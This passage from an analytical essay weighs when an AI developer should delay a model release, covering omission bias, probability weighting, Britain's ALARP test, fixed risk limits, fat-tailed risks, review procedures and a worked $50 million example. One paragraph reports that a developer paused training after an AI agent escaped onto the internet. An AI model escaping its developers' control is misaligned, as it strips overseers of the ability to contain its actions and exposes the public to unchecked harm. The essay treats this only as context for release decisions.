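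The evidence for omission bias is stronger for blame than for decisions. In a successful 2020 repeat of a classic experiment, 313 participants judged harm more immoral when someone caused it by acting than by failing to act, according to *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in FORRT's replication database. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found a moderate effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgements of blame, and there was some sign that researchers had published positive results more readily than negative ones.

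People also seem to prefer action in some business settings. In an experiment about production processes, Ritov and Baron (*Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, 1995) found that people judged changing the process more favourably than leaving it alone, unless they knew the change had turned out worse.

What counts as an omission depends on the default. When Ritov and Baron told people that they would have to act to keep things as they were, people preferred to let things change. Announcing a launch date makes release the default, because someone must then step in to stop it. Omission bias could therefore favour going ahead. This may have happened with the Challenger launch, where the countdown would continue unless the engineers could justify stopping it.

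Written descriptions of a small risk can also make it seem larger than it is. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated how much weight people give to a described chance of losing money. Their formula for a probability p is:

p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

Probability weighting turns a 1 per cent chance into a weight of about 4 per cent, and a 2 per cent chance into about 6.2 per cent. If a hold cuts the risk from 2 to 1 per cent, the reduction then feels like 2.3 percentage points. For a $20 billion harm, the hold would seem to avert about $450 million of expected harm instead of $200 million.

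People can almost ignore an outcome's probability when the outcome is vivid. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1 per cent chance of the shock and $10 for a 99 per cent chance. When the threat was losing $20, the answers for the same chances were $1 and $18. If people react to an AI catastrophe as they do to a shock, an executive who hears a detailed story about one could decide to hold back a model at almost any level of risk. She could also undervalue safety work that cuts the risk from 2 to 0.1 per cent, since both risks would feel frightening.

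Fear of blame may add to this caution. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* links parents' reluctance to vaccinate to how guilty they expect to feel if the vaccine harms their child. An official might be slow to approve a new technology for the same reason.

### Which biases are likely to win?

In a company, the biases and incentives that favour release are probably stronger than those that favour delay. Managers see sales figures every day, and most have learned about launches from ones that went well. The company keeps the revenue from an early release, may pay for only part of the harm, and may fear falling behind rivals. Some staff will favour delay, especially those who study detailed descriptions of disasters. The company as a whole may become more cautious for a while after a frightening incident or before a share sale. A very large company with a valuable reputation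 also has more to lose than a small one.

A regulator is more likely to be too cautious. It earns nothing from a launch, learns about many risks from written files, and attracts more blame for approving a harmful product than for holding back a good one. But deadlines can reverse this, as the surge in drug approvals just before review targets suggests. NASA approved both shuttle flights too readily, even though it was a public agency without customers to lose. It ran the shuttle as well as judging its safety, so its position was closer to an AI developer's than to an outside regulator's.

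There is little direct evidence of these biases at AI developers, and no published experiment appears to have tested them on the people who make release decisions. Most of what outsiders know about schedule pressure comes from former or anonymous employees, and much of it concerns OpenAI. When Jan Leike resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety research in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. One person told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff.

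In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some people who tested OpenAI's models now had days to do work that once took months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That could be true, so shorter tests alone don't prove that the company gave too much weight to speed. People who leave a company in protest are also more likely to speak out than those who think it struck the right balance.

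A more recent case suggests the opposite. In September 2026, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its developer conference, whereas NASA's managers had kept flying to meet a date more than a year away. But OpenAI had just paused training after an agent escaped onto the internet, so the danger was fresh in people's minds. A similar decision after a year without incidents would be a better test.

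## Which decision rules guard against a distorted estimate?

A company can't remove every bias from its estimates, but it can choose a rule that works tolerably well when an estimate is wrong. One such rule builds in a margin of safety by requiring the company to wait unless the losses from delay would far exceed the harm that waiting prevents. British courts have applied a test of this kind since 1949.

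### A margin in favour of safety

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered the death of a miner crushed by the collapse of an underground roadway. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much. The court held that a mine's owner must weigh the risk against the "money, time or trouble" needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Safety specialists call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test covers delay because time counts as a sacrifice.

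An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a precaution only if its benefits exceed its costs. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a company must take a precaution unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to skip the precaution, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it fell on the Thiokol engineers who wanted to delay.

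HSE has no formula for deciding when a precaution's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures submitted to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Under those figures, a precaution could cost up to three times its benefit for risks to workers, two times for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. The pipeline operators' association UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026).

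In the example, a four-week hold on a model worth $50 million a week costs $200 million and averts $200 million of expected harm. The table shows how each factor changes the decision.

| Disproportion factor | Longest hold required for the same cut in risk | Smallest cut in risk that requires a four-week hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the basic test) | 4 weeks | 1 percentage point |
| 2 | 8 weeks | 0.5 points |
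| 3 | 12 weeks | 0.33 points |
| 10 | 40 weeks | 0.1 points |

With a factor of 10, the company would still hold the system back when it should, even if its estimate of the harm averted was ten times too low. But if the estimate was right, the rule could make the company give up $2 billion to avert $200 million of expected harm.

HSE also limits what a company may count as a cost. A 2004 draft of its guidance, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist*, says that if an oil platform stops work for a safety improvement and the oil stays in the ground, the operator may count the interest lost on the delayed income but not the full value of the oil. If lost production is a large part of the case against a precaution, the operator must show that doing the work during a planned shutdown would not change the result. An AI company following these rules could not count postponed sales as lost,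 and would have to explain why it couldn't do the safety work before the model was ready.

The checklist counts all the harm to the public but only the company's own costs. This removes the company's incentive to ignore harm that falls on others. Leaving out what the public gives up makes little difference for a new pipeline valve, but for an AI model that would help doctors, it would leave out the patients who go without that help. A regulator would therefore have to change the rule before applying it to AI.

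HSE describes Britain's record on workplace safety as one of the best in the world, but that doesn't show how much the ALARP test contributed. The evidence of the test's drawbacks is more direct. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported that the way people interpreted "reasonably practicable" encouraged risk aversion and added cost and time to nuclear projects. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government accepted the taskforce's finding that nuclear regulation had become "overly cautious and too slow". The taskforce was not a neutral trial of the test, because the prime minister had asked for radical reforms to speed up delivery, as its chair, Fingleton (2025), notes in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*. Still, an overcautious rule can also harm people. If a reactor opens late and a coal plant runs for longer, the delay harms those who breathe the plant's smoke.

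*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes ALARP for frontier AI. It observes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem infinite, and suggests that ALARP eases this problem. ALARP can do so only if someone puts a finite value on the loss, because otherwise no delay, however long, could be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

### Limits that benefits cannot override

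A company could pass the ALARP test while running a very high risk if every way of reducing that risk was hugely expensive, so HSE also sets upper limits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 guide, treats a risk above the limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. A worker's chance of dying because of the activity should be no more than 1 in 1,000 a year, and a member of the public's no more than 1 in 10,000. At a large industrial site, the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year.

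The basic test measures only how much waiting reduces the risk, while a fixed limit applies to the risk that remains. Suppose the 2 per cent risk in the example applied to a year of use, and the disaster would kill at least 50 people. The risk would then be 100 times HSE's limit for an industrial site. The four-week hold would halve the risk, but it would still be 50 times the limit, so the company could not release the model.

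HSE based its limit for large accidents on the risk from industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which ministers had judged only just tolerable. Nobody has made an equivalent judgement for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, rather than for the likelihood and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, and urged it to state the maximum risk it would accept.

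A stated maximum level of risk would have a clear advantage over marginal risk because it would stay the same whatever competitors released. When a company judges marginal risk, it compares its model with its rivals', so the standard gets looser each time a rival releases something more dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that total risk could rise this way without anyone noticing.

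But applying a fixed limit requires an estimate of the risk, and a company that wants to launch has a reason to estimate the risk at just below the limit. HSE also warns that basing limits on worst cases can lead analysts to systematically overestimate risk. In Gan's model, a ceiling on monthly risk raised the total chance of catastrophe when safety research was weak, because the ceiling prolonged the dangerous period.

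HSE also says that its individual limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, construction workers had a 1 in 21,438 chance of dying at work, less than a twentieth of the maximum. Britain's experience therefore provides little evidence of what happens when such a limit would stop a profitable activity.

### When the worst cases dominate

The ALARP test and fixed limits both need at least a rough estimate of the risk. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that for some disasters the estimate depends mostly on extreme outcomes that people know almost nothing about.

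His argument concerns fat-tailed risks, for which the probability of an outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. The table shows why this matters, using four sizes of disaster. The chance of a $1 billion disaster is 2 per cent in every column, but the columns differ in how much the probability falls with each tenfold increase in size.

| Size of disaster | Expected harm if 100 times less likely | Expected harm if 10 times less likely | Expected harm if 5 times less likely |
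|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $10 billion | $2 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| $100 billion | $0.2 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| $1 trillion | $0.02 million | $20 million | $160 million |
| Total | $22 million | $80 million | $300 million |

In the last column, more than half of the expected harm comes from a disaster with a 0.016 per cent chance. No company will make enough releases to learn from experience which column is right, because a $100 billion disaster would happen on average once in 5,000 releases in the third column and once in 1,250 in the fourth.

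More records may not help either. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) argues that most cyberattacks come from criminals who want money and choose minor targets. The worst attacks would come from people who want to cause damage, and they would target the systems that everyone shares. An organisation would learn little about those attacks from a longer history of thefts.

Weitzman went further by combining fat tails with a standard economic formula in which the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. The expected benefit of making ruin slightly less likely is then infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". He listed "runaway computer systems" among a handful of dangers that might be comparable with climate change, though he thought climate change was the most worrying. He also acknowledged that taking the theorem too literally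 might stop all progress.

Nordhaus (2010) replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the result is infinite only if the tail is very fat and the possible loss is unlimited. The formula implies that people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small its chance of hitting the Earth, and societies plainly do not behave that way.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, showed that the expected benefit becomes finite once the possible loss has any upper limit. A thin-tailed risk can then justify more caution than a fat-tailed one, because it may make moderately bad outcomes more likely. In his example, the chance of at least 3°C of warming is 22 per cent with the thin tail and 16 per cent with the fat tail. He also noted that society can't insure fully against everything. If there were 12 possible catastrophes and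 each seemed to justify spending 10 per cent of national income, the total would be 120 per cent.

These replies remove the infinite result, but most of Weitzman's practical warning still stands. He had limited the loss himself, and argued that the answer then depends on the limit, which nobody knows how to choose. In the last column of the table, limiting the loss to $10 billion gives an expected harm of $60 million, while limiting it to $1 trillion gives five times as much.

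Nordhaus suggests a useful check for decisions such as how far from a fault line to allow buildings. A planner could first consider earthquakes that happen once in 100 years, then once in 1,000 years, and so on. If the safe distance stops changing, the planner can ignore anything rarer. An AI company could similarly add larger and larger disasters to its calculation and see whether its decision changes.

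An organisation should count a disaster in favour of waiting only if waiting would make it less likely. If a four-week hold fixes a weakness that helps small-time fraudsters, the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is the same with or without the hold, so that disaster has no bearing on the decision. Waiting could also create an extreme risk, for example by letting a careless rival take the lead.

### Procedures

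A company can also decide, before it sees any test results, which ones would stop a release. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes companies' safety frameworks as attempts to do this, with thresholds that trigger steps such as pausing deployment. An executive who commits to a threshold early is less likely to lower it later, when the lost sales are close. But a company can usually rewrite its own threshold, as Anthropic did when it abandoned its promise to pause. A threshold set too early may also turn out to be based on the wrong measure.

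Organisations can also have different people estimate the harm and the cost. When HSE published its 2001 guide, two committees shared the work of setting limits on exposure to toxic chemicals. A scientific committee assessed the danger and looked for a level of exposure with minimal risk. If it could not find one, a committee with a broader role weighed workers' health against the cost of protecting them. In an AI company, the safety team could record its estimates of p0, p1 and L before seeing any sales forecasts, and the finance team could estimate c without seeing the test results. Each team might still exaggerate to influence the final decision. Neither would normally estimate what the public loses, so the company would have to give that job to someone else.

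Outside reviewers can correct estimates skewed in the company's favour. A company may ignore reviewers who can only publish their findings, unless customers, investors or regulators care about those findings. Reviewers who can stop a release are harder to ignore, but they may become too cautious for fear of blame, as critics say the FDA has. Companies may also start writing their estimates to satisfy the reviewer. The nuclear taskforce's final report, quoted by NEI Magazine, recommended that safety cases again serve the companies that run nuclear sites, instead of being "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

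Companies could also record their forecasts and score them later. A common method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose each release has a 2 per cent chance of disaster, and one forecaster correctly says so while another says 0.1 per cent. If thirty releases pass without a disaster, which is more likely than not, the second forecaster will have the better score. Companies can learn more by scoring forecasts of common events, such as how many customers will leave during a hold or how often testers will get past a new safeguard.

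A standard form can make it harder to leave something out. For new drugs, FDA reviewers complete a benefit-risk framework that covers the disease, existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. Under each heading, they set out the evidence and its uncertainties separately from their conclusions. An AI company could complete a similar framework for releasing a model now and for releasing it four weeks later. But people can fill in a form to justify a decision they have already made, and the FDA's version does not require reviewers to put benefits and risks in the same units.

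### The $50 million example with ranges

So far the example has used a single number for each input, and the harm averted equalled the cost of delay. The table gives each input three possible values. The low and high values for the cut in risk come from the false delay and false approval in the first section, and those for the size of the harm match the uncertainty in the cybercrime estimate. The other ranges are assumptions. The third column shows the harm averted minus the cost of delay as that input alone moves from its low to its high value.

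| Input | Low, middle and high values | Net gain from waiting at low and high values | Value of knowing the input in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk (p0 − p1) | 0.05, 1 and 5 points | −$190 million, +$800 million | $72 million |
| Size of the harm (L) | $4, $20 and $40 billion | −$160 million, +$200 million | $42 million |
| Cost of a week's delay (c) | $25, $50 and $100 million | +$100 million, −$200 million | $14 million |
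| Length of the hold (t) | 3, 4 and 6 weeks | +$50 million, −$100 million | nothing |

Suppose each input's middle value has a 50 per cent chance of being right, its low and high values have a 25 per cent chance each, and the inputs are independent. The average cut in risk is then 1.76 percentage points and the average harm is $21 billion, so waiting averts $370 million of expected harm. The average delay is 4.25 weeks and the average weekly cost is $56 million, so waiting costs $239 million. The company should wait, although the middle values alone gave a tie.

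Yet the hold has only a 41 per cent chance of averting more than it costs, and a 50 per cent chance of averting less. Waiting is better on average because the gain is so large if it cuts the risk by five points. An executive who considered only which outcome was more likely would release the model.

The last column of the table shows how much the company would gain, on average, by learning an input's true value before deciding. It would wait if it knew that the cut in risk was five points, but release the model at once if it knew that the cut was one point or less. Being able to choose raises the average gain from $131 million to $203 million, so the information is worth $72 million. Delay costs $56 million a week, so it would be worth holding the release for up to nine days to run a test that revealed the true cut in risk. Knowing the length of the hold in advance is worth nothing, because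 the company would wait whether it took three weeks or six.

The margin ALARP requires matters most in the middle case. If waiting is known to cut the risk by one point, it averts $210 million in harm on average and costs $239 million. The basic test favours release, but a disproportion factor of 2 would require the company to wait. If waiting cuts the risk by only 0.05 points, it costs about 23 times the harm it averts, so even a factor of 10 would allow the release.

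With these ranges, a company that counted only a tenth of the harm would estimate the benefit of waiting at $37 million instead of $370 million, and would not wait.

The company could narrow its range of estimates for how much the fix cuts risk by having the same testers attack the model before and after the fix, with equal time and tools. It would also need to check whether criminals could do the same damage with a model that is already available. Together, these checks could show whether the fix makes much difference, though not the true probability of a disaster. In this example, the company should still wait as long as the chance of a five-point cut is above about 9 per cent, assuming the chance of the smallest cut stays at 25 per cent.

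To estimate the size of the harm, the company could study how many organisations share the vulnerable software and how quickly they could recover. Insurance claims would help it estimate ordinary losses, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that rare, severe events could come to make up most of the expected losses from AI agents. The weekly cost of delay is the easiest input to check, because a company can compare its forecasts with what customers did during earlier interruptions, such as the 19 days when Fable 5 was unavailable.
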